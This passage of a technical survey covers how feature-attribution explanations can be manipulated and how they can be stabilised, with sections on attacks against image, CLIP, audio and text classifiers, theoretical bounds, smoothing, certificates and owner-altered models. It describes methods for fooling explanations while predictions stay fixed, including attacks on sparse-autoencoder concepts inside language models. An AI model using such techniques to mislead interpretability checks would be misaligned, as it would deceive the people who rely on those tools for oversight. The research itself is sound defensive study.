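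One study tested six explanation methods, including integrated gradients, on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs each. One photograph in each pair supplied a target explanation map, and the attack altered the other so that its explanation would match the target. For example, a picture of a dog acquired the explanation of a picture of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. The main experiments used the VGG-16 network, and three other networks gave comparable results. Smoothing the explanations made them substantially harder to manipulate, even when the attack took the smoothing into account.

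If a gradient map can be made to look like almost any picture while the scores stay the same, it is poor evidence of what led the classifier to its label. The methods may still measure what they are meant to measure, since the gradient maps can be correct for both images, as in the truck example.

### Attacks without gradients

Both of these attacks need gradients from inside the network, which an outsider often can't obtain. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, 2022) instead used an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of an image and builds on the most successful ones. The attack needs only the classifier's output scores and the explanation map. On four pretrained networks, it steered several explanation methods towards chosen maps.

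The attack in *eXIAA* alters the image in a single step. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and its second choice is "cat". The attacker takes the cat picture that the classifier is most confident about, obtains its explanation, and selects the pixel values with the highest positive scores. The attacker then blends these values into the same positions in the dog photograph, with weight $\alpha$ for the cat and $1-\alpha$ for the dog.

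The paper sums the absolute changes in all attribution scores and divides by the original total. Its baseline is Gaussian noise at matching settings. The table shows results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, at $\alpha = 0.03$. The "share blended" is the fraction of the cat's positively scored values that the attacker used.

| Network | Share blended | Explanation change, attack | Explanation change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
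|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06% | 0.43% |
| Vision transformer | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34% | 0.06% |
| Vision transformer | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08% | 0.18% |

On ResNet-18, the attack was no better than noise at the smallest $\alpha$ and barely better at the next. On the vision transformer, it changed the explanation more than twice as much as noise did, but it also changed the output more. Noise at $\alpha = 0.12$ changed the transformer's explanations by 84.8% and its confidence by 1.01%. Noise therefore changed the explanation more than the attack did for about the same effect on confidence. The paper's argument for the attack is that it achieves a given change at a lower $\alpha$, which makes the alteration harder to see.

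### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labels a picture by comparing a numerical summary of the whole image with phrases such as "bench". A common heat map for CLIP compares the phrase with each small patch of the image separately. X-Shift, an attack introduced in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026), makes selected patches resemble a different phrase, such as "ground", while a separate term in its objective keeps the whole-image summary close to "bench".

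One experiment compared the highest-scoring patches in three versions of CLIP before and after an attack, using intersection over union. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet. On two collections of captioned photographs, it was 0.56 to 0.61 for MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 for Flickr30k, where the attack changed the explanation maps very little. Because both sets of patches are the same size, an intersection over union of 0.45 means that 62% of the top patches remained among the top patches after the attack, and 0.87 means that 93% did.

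The reported changes in probability are weak evidence that the predictions held. Under X-Shift, the probability for any phrase changed by at most 0.004. But Babadi and Karimipour also tried ordinary attacks on two example images, and these changed the label while moving the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. A change of 0.004 is therefore compatible with a new label. X-Shift did keep the label in both examples, with overlaps of 0.23 and 0.50. It is also unclear how much the term that redirects the map contributes, since removing it gave an overlap of 0.72, slightly lower than the 0.79 from the full attack.

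The altered heat map may be accurate about the patches, which have become more similar to "ground". But it doesn't explain the label, because CLIP takes the label from the summary.

### Audio detectors

A fixed limit on the change to each input value suits images better than sound, because whether people hear a noise depends on what else is playing. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, therefore penalised only noise above the masking threshold, the level below which the music hides it. They attacked three detectors of synthetic songs, using 100 recordings and two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation. For comparison, they ran an ordinary gradient attack and an adapted version of X-Shift.

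They scored each attempt by

$$\mathrm{AFS} = \Big(1 - \frac{C + T}{2}\Big)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{same label}]\cdot Q$$

where $C$ is the cosine similarity of the two maps, $T$ is their top-10 overlap, and $Q$ is the audio quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle factor is 1 if the label holds and 0 otherwise.

Kitłowski and colleagues then ranked the nine combinations of detector and attack, giving the lowest ranks to those whose explanations were easiest to manipulate. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer had a mean rank of 3.00, the convolutional network VGGish 4.17, and SpecTTTra, which tracks patterns over long stretches of music, 7.83. They conclude that attention-based networks, which include transformers, are especially easy to manipulate. But the Audio Spectrogram Transformer and SpecTTTra, the most and least fragile detectors, are both attention-based.

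Some of SpecTTTra's apparent resistance may come from the quality factor. After the masking attack, its recordings had a median score of 3.77 out of 4.5 on a standard quality measure, compared with 4.43 for VGGish. The ranks also don't measure how far the maps moved. Dense rock and electronic tracks were the easiest to attack, while classical and acoustic recordings with frequent silences were the hardest, probably because they hide less noise.

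### Text classifiers

A word can't change by a tiny amount, so attacks on text replace whole words, usually with near-synonyms. An early example, the attack in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), replaces up to half of the words, starting with the most important. At each step, it looks for the replacement that alters the explanation most without changing the label.

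In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) masked each word in turn to rank the words by how much they affected the explanation. Starting with the most influential, they tried several near-synonyms of the same part of speech and kept the one that changed the explanation most without changing the predicted label. They tested the attack on five datasets and six network architectures. It lowered the correlation between the original and new explanations for gradient maps, integrated gradients and attention weights, which record how much a network draws on each word.

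In one example, a classifier assigned a news item about an air base in Romania to the category "World". After a few words were replaced, the correlation between the old and new word scores was −0.07, while the classifier's confidence only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. But one replacement turned "rumsfeld" into "clinton", which changes what the sentence says, so some of the change in the explanation may be appropriate. In a film review, "power" became "wattage", which preserves the meaning but would sound odd to most readers.

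Reported success depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a small language model. They generated 50 examples for each combination of measure and success threshold. One of their measures was rank-biased overlap:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d} \cap B_{:d}|}{d}$$

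Here $A_{:d}$ and $B_{:d}$ are the top $d$ words of the two explanations. A smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first few words.

The table shows success rates for attacks on short descriptions of medical symptoms. An attack succeeds if the similarity falls to 50%. For the second column, Burger and colleagues gave partial credit when a synonym replaced a word.

| Measure | Success rate | With credit for synonyms |
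|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard similarity | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

Burger and colleagues define the Kendall distance as the number of positions at which the two lists have different words, so one new word near the top can put every later word out of place. They attribute the attack success rate under this measure mainly to LIME's own sampling noise. Under Jaccard similarity, the success rate falls for a different reason, which is that the corrected measure accounts for similarity between words. If an attack changes "vomit" to "puked" and LIME then lists "puked", the uncorrected measure counts one reason as lost and another as new, although a patient would see the same reason. The correction may go too far, because its word vectors probably give some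 similarity even to unrelated words such as "good" and "frog".

Forcing a larger change in an explanation can also make the text worse. To reduce the similarity to 30%, the attack turned a sensible account of headaches into one about "agony relievers" that "don't appears to aiding much". A person would notice these changes, unlike those in the truck photograph.

### Concepts inside a language model

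Some explanations describe a language model's internal state instead of scoring the input. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that translates this state into a short list of active units, which researchers try to match with concepts. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much the list changes when an attacker replaces or adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. They used three language models and four datasets, with 200 pairs of texts for each combination.

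A single well-chosen token reduced the overlap with the original list of active units to roughly 20% to 30%. The attack consistently failed only at switching on the units with the lowest activation, many of which probably never respond to anything.

The attack doesn't require the new token to preserve the meaning, and a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Li and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers on the language model's internal state to detect broad properties, such as whether a text was harmful or positive. The rate at which these classifiers missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points after the attack. The broad properties were still detectable, but this check could have missed a finer shift in meaning.

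Even without an adversary, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66% to 73%, so ordinary rewording already changes about 30% of the list. The attack could switch off about 90% of the individual units it targeted, but the synonyms switched off none. Judging by the attack alone would therefore greatly overestimate how easily these units change in normal use.

### What an attacker needs

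Every attack in this family requires the attacker to control the input before it reaches the model. The attacks by Ghorbani et al., Dombrowski et al., Kitłowski et al. and Li et al. also need gradients, which usually means having a copy of the model. X-Shift also needs gradients, although Babadi and Karimipour say in their introduction that it requires no access to the model's parameters. The attacks by Vitrack Tamam, Ivankay et al. and Burger et al., and the one in *eXIAA*, need only output scores and explanations.

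An attacker without access to the target's gradients can sometimes use a similar model to prepare the input. When Babadi and Karimipour made their changes using one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and applied them to the larger ViT-L/14, the overlap of the top patches was 0.63. In the opposite direction it was 0.86, so little of the effect carried over. Ivankay and colleagues report that their altered texts also worked against classifiers and explanation methods unknown to the attacker.

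Attacks that use only a model's outputs can be slow, because the attacker has to request a new explanation for every candidate. Burger and colleagues dropped full-length film reviews after estimating that the examples would take about 125 days of continuous computation on one graphics processor.

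## Mathematical results on why explanations move and how far

A successful attack shows that an explanation can move but not why, and when an attack fails, a better one might still work. For some explanation methods, mathematical analysis can help with both problems. The two-feature function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ illustrates much of the argument. Its output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00).

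At the first input, the gradient is (1, 0), so a tiny increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount and a tiny increase in $x_2$ leaves it unchanged. At the second input, the gradient is (0, 1). The inputs are 0.014 apart and the gradients are 1.41 apart, so the explanation has moved 100 times as far as the input. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach each other from opposite sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$.

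Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) flips too. Along the straight path from the baseline to (1.00, 0.99), $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, so the gradient is (1, 0) and the scores are (1.00, 0). At the other input, the scores are (0, 1.00).

Shapley values change little between the two inputs. If 0 represents an absent feature, revealing $x_1$ at the first input adds 1.00 to the output if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, which averages to 0.505. Revealing $x_2$ adds 0.99 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.495. The two scores swap at the second input, so each changes by only 0.01, but the top-ranked feature still changes, as it does under the other two methods.

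Both gradients correctly describe the output's sensitivity, but only very locally. Someone who starts at (1.00, 0.99) and follows the gradient to lower the output to 0.95 will reduce $x_1$ alone. The output will stop falling at 0.99, where $x_2$ begins to determine it.

The jump comes from the function itself. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that a robustness metric should reveal weaknesses of the attribution method, not the network. They criticise existing metrics for largely ignoring differences in the model's outputs. Accounting for outputs wouldn't be enough in this example, because the outputs are identical and the metric would still treat the jump as a weakness of the gradient method.

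### Curvature and the number of inputs

In a smooth model, the Hessian $H$ describes how the gradient varies from place to place. It is the table of second derivatives, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never moves. Ghorbani and colleagues use the approximation to explain why attacks become more effective as the number of inputs grows. Their simplest nonlinear model is $S = g(w^\top x)$, a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a curve $g$. A perturbation changes every entry of its gradient by the same proportion:

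$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\; w^\top\delta$$

If the attacker raises each input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers each input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, then $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For $d$ inputs, that sum is about $\sqrt{d}$ if the weights are all similar in magnitude and their squares add up to 1.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, $w^\top\delta$ is about 12 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values and 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072. Random directions would give about 0.03 in both cases. The approximation is not accurate for a value as large as 12, but the comparison fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that explanations were more robust on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

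This model doesn't explain how a saliency map can shift from a truck to a cloud. A perturbation scales every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so the map is unchanged after the normalisation that Ghorbani and colleagues apply. The perturbation that alters the gradient most also alters the output most, which an attacker wants to keep fixed.

The explanation can shift only if the model has at least two units, as in $S = g(w^\top x) + g(u^\top x)$. The gradient is then a mixture of $w$ and $u$, in proportions that depend on the input. An attacker who raises one weighted sum and lowers the other can keep the output constant while the gradient map changes from resembling $w$ to resembling $u$. For a two-layer network, Ghorbani and colleagues show analytically that the input direction that changes the explanation most can differ from the one that changes the prediction most. They also compared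 the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and described them as orthogonal.

Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which makes them piecewise linear, like the max function, with kinks where the pieces meet. The Hessian is zero on each piece and undefined at the kinks, so the approximation based on it misses the jumps in the gradient. The zero Hessian also hampers attackers, because their search would find no direction in which the gradient changes. Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran their searches on a smoothed copy of the network and tested the resulting images on the original.

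### An upper limit on the change

Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit on how far the gradient can turn while the model's output stays constant. Imagine walking round a hill at a fixed height, carrying an arrow that always points straight uphill. The height corresponds to the output and the arrow to the gradient, which is always perpendicular to the path. The arrow turns slowly on a broad, round hill, but swings round within a few steps where the path bends sharply.

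Curvature is the amount the arrow turns per unit of distance walked. On a circle of radius $r$ it is $1/r$. If the curvature never exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$ in size, the total change is at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the length of the walk:

$$\lVert n(x) - n(x')\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(x, x') \le \beta\, C\; d_S(x, x')$$

Here $n$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, which doesn't affect the relative importance of the features. The distance $d_S$ is the length of the shortest route from $x$ to $x'$ on which the output stays constant. The second inequality is for networks that use a smooth substitute for ReLU,

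$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and the theorem assumes that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby.

For the max function, the path of constant output from (1.00, 0.99) runs up to the corner at (1, 1) and then left to (0.99, 1.00). The arrow makes a quarter turn at the corner, where the curvature is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that $d_S$ can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images may be far apart along the surface of constant output. The actual change may be much smaller than the limit, so a high limit doesn't prove that an attack exists.

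A later theorem drops the requirement of constant output. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, add up the changes in the gradient along any path from the original input to the altered one and obtain

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\rVert \le H^*\, L$$

where $H^*$ is the largest size the Hessian reaches and $L$ is the length of the path. If $H^*$ applies everywhere, we can choose the straight path, and $L$ is simply the size of the perturbation. They also show that $H^*$ is limited by the size of the weights in each layer and by the sharpness $\beta$. A developer can therefore stabilise gradients by using smaller weights, a smaller $\beta$ or a direct penalty on the Hessian.

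### Smoothing the explanation

The quickest remedy is to smooth only the copy of the model used to compute the explanation, leaving the original unchanged. Dombrowski and colleagues do this by replacing every ReLU in the copy with softplus, which they call β-smoothing. We can apply it to the example because $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

| Sharpness $\beta$ | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Output at both |
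|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 1.003 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 1.06 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.69 |

At $\beta = 1$, the distance between the two gradients is only 0.007 instead of 1.41. But these are gradients of a smoothed function that outputs about 1.69 where the model outputs 1.00. A constant gap would leave the gradient unchanged, but this gap varies with the input and is only 0.05 at (3, 0), so the smoothed gradient describes the sensitivities of a different function. To more decimal places, the gradients at $\beta = 1$ are (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), so the ranking still flips.

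Dombrowski and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well in practice, and that lowering $\beta$ brought manipulated maps back towards the originals. At small values of $\beta$, gradient maps also came to resemble those from other methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies has a similar effect. Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature of (1.00, 0.99). Then $x_1$ is the larger feature in 52.8% of the copies, and the average gradient is about (0.53, 0.47). The model's output averages 1.05 over the noisy copies, and the average gradient is exactly the gradient of this averaged output. At (0.99, 1.00) the two gradient values swap, so each changes by 0.06. With 50 copies the standard error is 0.07, so sampling noise would hide the change.

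For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing gives the same result as SmoothGrad averaged over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, with the noise drawn from a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they report only that the two methods' maps look alike. β-smoothing takes much less computation because it needs one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

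The attack experiments showed that smoothed maps are harder to manipulate, even for an attacker who accounts for the smoothing. In 100 such attacks on SmoothGrad with 10 copies and on β-smoothing with $\beta = 0.8$, the images also changed at least as visibly as without smoothing. But smoothing doesn't rule out manipulation, because the theoretical limit shrinks with $\beta$ without reaching zero.

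### Training a smoother model

If the model itself is smooth, the function that makes the prediction is also the one being explained. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues trained networks with softplus instead of ReLU, used weight decay to push the weights towards zero, and penalised the size of the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so they estimated its size from random directions.

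They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. The table gives the average correlation between the maps from before and after the noise was added. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers.

| Explanation method | No special measures | All three measures |
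|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The effect on accuracy depends on how strongly each method is applied. Very strong weight decay reduced accuracy drastically, a $\beta$ below 5 reduced it slightly, and a heavy Hessian penalty also lowered it. Moderate weight decay raised accuracy. Networks trained without it stayed below 86.5%, while the best reached 88%. Weight decay is a routine part of training, but the comparison network in the table had none, so the gain over a typical network is probably smaller than the gain shown in the table.

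The paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but nobody searched for the most damaging noise, so the measured gains apply to typical perturbations. The evidence for the worst case is the theoretical limit, which describes how the maximum scales but may be far above it.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) observed in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* that standard adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its predicted labels unchanged under attack, did not produce robust saliency maps.

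Lower curvature also does little to stabilize a ranking when two features are nearly tied, as the smoothed max function shows. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) proposes R2ET, a training method that widens the gaps between feature scores without targeting curvature. If two features score 0.8 and 0.2, their order holds as long as each score moves by less than 0.3. If they score 0.5025 and 0.4975, they tie when each moves 0.0025 toward the other. However, widening the gaps changes the model, so a model that depends equally on two features would have to depend more on one of them.

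### Certificates for a saliency map

A certificate is a guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size can change an explanation by more than a stated amount, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The size is usually the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, whereas the attacks on photographs limited the change to each pixel value separately.

The simplest certificate uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece, so the gradient map cannot change unless the input moves at least as far as the nearest kink, where two pieces meet. For the max function at (1.00, 0.99), that distance is 0.007. Levine and colleagues credit Lee and co-authors with a certificate of this kind.

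Levine and colleagues' own certificate works for any classifier. They take a noisy copy of the image, compute its gradient map, and replace the highest-scoring pixels with 1 and the rest with 0. After many copies, each pixel's average $\bar h_i$ is the share of copies in which it ranked near the top. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then pixel $i$ stays ahead of pixel $j$ under every perturbation of length up to $\rho$, provided that

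$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge \bar h_j$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.03$, and a pixel ranks near the top in 90% of copies. It will then stay ahead of every pixel that does so in 75% or fewer. These comparisons also give a guarantee for the overlap between two maps. If, for example, the 600th pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 1,400th, then at least 600 of the top 1,000 pixels will remain in the top 1,000.

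The certificate has to allow for error because the averages come from a limited number of copies. With the usual 50 copies, the error margin for an ImageNet photograph is 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two pixels' scores would have to differ by at least 0.79, which makes the certificate useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which cut the margin to 0.031. Even then, only the version with ones and zeros gave satisfactory guarantees, not ordinary SmoothGrad scores. The classifier keeps its accuracy, because the noise affects only the explanation, but each map takes thousands of gradient computations.

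Their ImageNet results include guarantees for perturbations of length $\rho = 0.03$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Such a perturbation can change a single value by about 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, or all 150,528 values by about 0.02 each. The attack on the truck photograph could change every value by 8, for a total length of about 12. That is about 400 times $\rho$, so these guarantees don't cover the attacks that motivated them.

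A guaranteed overlap of 60% doesn't tell a viewer which pixels to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They count how often it falls among the top K% over many noisy copies. If it is in or out of that group in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, they certify it as important or unimportant, and otherwise they abstain. The result holds for all perturbations shorter than

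$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is 0.067. At (1.00, 0.99) in the max example, $x_1$ is the larger feature in only 52.8% of the noisy copies, so the method would abstain on both features. At (1.00, 0.70), $x_1$ is larger in 98% of the copies, so the method would certify it. Abstaining near a tie is sensible, because the reader learns that the order is uncertain.

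More noise increases the radius, but the network handles noisier images less well, so the maps deteriorate. Because a high share of certified pixels doesn't show that a map is accurate, Anani and colleagues also checked whether the certified pixels lay on the right object in a grid of several images, and whether removing them lowered the classifier's confidence. They compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers and found the best balance in LRP and in RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output.

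Both certificates apply to the smoothed map of ones and zeros. A user who looks at the ordinary gradient map has no guarantee.

### Certificates for the prediction

Some certificates guarantee a different property that is also called "stability". *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a set of selected features, which is stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more features are added. The input does not change, and the attribution is computed only once.

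One of their examples is a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle. The classifier still labels it "loggerhead sea turtle" when the researchers mask everything except the patches LIME selected, but the label changes to "coral reef" when they reveal three more patches.

Their procedure for images goes as follows:

1. Divide the image into 196 patches and compute an attribution.
2. Keep the top 25%, which is 49 patches, mask the other 147 and record the predicted label.
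3. Choose a radius $r$, the largest number of patches to add back, and draw a random set from all the possible additions of up to $r$ patches.
4. Run the model with those patches revealed and note whether the label is still the same.
5. Repeat the last two steps $N$ times. The share of draws that keep the label is the estimated stability rate.

Most draws are larger additions because there are many more of them than smaller ones. For $r = 3$, 98% of the 529,544 possible sets contain exactly three patches.

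To ensure that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the number of draws must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Jin and colleagues set both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.1, which gives $\ln(20)/0.02 \approx 149.8$, or 150 draws. The number doesn't depend on the size of the image or on $r$, but reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would raise it to about 15,000.

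They call this soft stability, in contrast to hard stability, which requires that no addition of up to $r$ features changes the label. Their test for the hard version needs fewer draws:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With the same settings, 22 draws are enough. If the label stays the same in all 22, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of the possible additions would change it. For $r = 3$, 10% is still more than 50,000 sets of additions, so the test falls well short of showing hard stability. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough when the stakes are high and there is an adversary.

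The older method, MuS, from Xue and co-authors, does rule out every addition up to its radius, but only for a smoothed classifier. That classifier averages its predictions over many versions of the input, in which each feature survives with probability $\lambda$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its two highest class probabilities, the guarantee covers

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

added features. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, $r$ is 1.2, so only one added patch is safe. Even a perfectly confident classifier would get no further than two. A smaller $\lambda$ extends the guarantee but hides more of the input and lowers accuracy.

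Jin and colleagues' procedure works on the original classifier and doesn't have this drawback. They found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. On 2,000 ImageNet images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and every method did better than a random selection of patches. The methods were harder to tell apart on 10,653 tweets. The rates depend on how the researchers mask features and on the 25% cut-off. Masked images are also unlike the images most classifiers were trained on.

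A high stability rate doesn't imply that similar inputs get similar attributions. Suppose a model approves an application when $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is at least 0.5. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient selects $x_1$, and the model approves with $x_1$ alone and with both features, so the explanation is perfectly stable in Jin and colleagues' sense. At (0.99, 1.00) the same is true of $x_2$, so the attribution shifts entirely from one feature to the other between two nearby inputs.

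Conversely, an attribution can stay the same for every input while the features it selects fail to preserve the prediction when others are added. The linear model $f = x_1 - 2x_2$ has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient attribution never changes. At (1, 1), an explanation that selects only the feature with a positive score consists of $x_1$. The output is 1 with $x_1$ alone and −1 when $x_2$ is added, so if the sign decides the label, the predicted label changes.

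### When a useful explanation has to jump

Smoothing and certificates are meant to limit how far explanations move, but some movement is unavoidable when explanations must show people how to change a decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) consider attributions as advice on which way to change the input. They call an attribution method recourse sensitive if users can get the result they want by following its direction whenever that result is within reach. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous, meaning that its attributions never jump.

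One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. In a simplified version, let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person. The site computes $x^2$ and accepts the picture if $x$ is at least 0.3 or at most −0.3. The user can change $x$ by up to 0.4.

At $x = -0.15$, the user can succeed only by darkening the background, because lightening it would reach at most 0.25. At $x = 0.15$, only lightening works. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.1 and positive above 0.1. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. The user cannot tell from a score of zero which way to go, even though either direction would work at that point.

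The gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, and SmoothGrad gives the same result. This explanation changes gradually, but it is zero at $x = 0$, so it gives the user no direction there. When Fokkema and colleagues applied several methods, including LIME and SHAP, to a picture at such a point, every map was flat, and following any of them would have left the contrast unchanged. A counterfactual explanation that names the nearest acceptable picture always gives usable advice, but it switches from "darken" to "lighten" at zero. Exact ties may be rare, but many users can be close enough to one that someone with a nearly identical picture would get the opposite advice.

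The conflict doesn't arise for every model. If the acceptable inputs form a single region without dents or holes, as they do for a linear classifier, then the direction to the nearest acceptable input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The picture example doesn't meet this condition because its acceptable inputs form two separate regions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably show how a model would respond to changes in its input. This holds at any input, not only in borderline cases, and it limits what a reader can infer from the scores even when they barely move.

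Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving users every direction that would work instead of just one. Someone with $x = 0.05$ or $x = -0.05$ would then learn that they can either darken or lighten the background. The list still changes at −0.1 and 0.1, where one option goes out of reach, but the advice no longer reverses between two nearly identical pictures.

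## Experiments that alter the model

The attacks and guarantees described so far take the model as given, but a model's owner can change the model itself. An altered model can give misleading explanations for every input without any change to the inputs, whereas an altered photograph affects only its own explanation and the alteration has to be too small to notice. The owner only has to keep the predictions on ordinary data the same, which is a weak restriction because many models agree on ordinary data but differ in their internal workings or in how they respond to unusual inputs.

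### Recoding the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, made a change with no effect on any prediction. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value, so that black became −1 and white became 0, and cancelled the shift inside a second network. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ and adds a constant $b$, called the bias. If $m$ is the shift, replacing $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ gives

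$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks give identical predictions, with an accuracy of 98.3%.

A model with one input pixel, a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 outputs 2 for a white pixel, which has the value 1. The recoding subtracts 1 from the pixel's value, making it 0, and raises the bias to 2, so the output is still 2. The gradient is 2 in both versions, but gradient × input falls from 2 to 0.

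The digit networks behaved the same way. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet (which looks for the input patterns that activate a network's units) gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave different maps, because both use zero as the reference point. SmoothGrad averages another method's maps, and it passed or failed when that method did.

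For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. A baseline of zeros represents a black image in the first coding and a white one in the second, so the maps differed. When Kindermans and colleagues instead used the darkest pixel value in each dataset, the baseline was black in both codings and the maps agreed. They then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. The uniform baseline no longer represented a black image, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat maps.

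Kindermans and colleagues regard this as a failure of the attribution methods. For integrated gradients, the failure is more precisely in the rule for choosing the baseline. If the baseline shifts with the data, $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path stay the same, so the scores do too. But a reader who sees only the finished map can't check which baseline the owner chose or how the owner coded the data.

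### Models that agree on all the data

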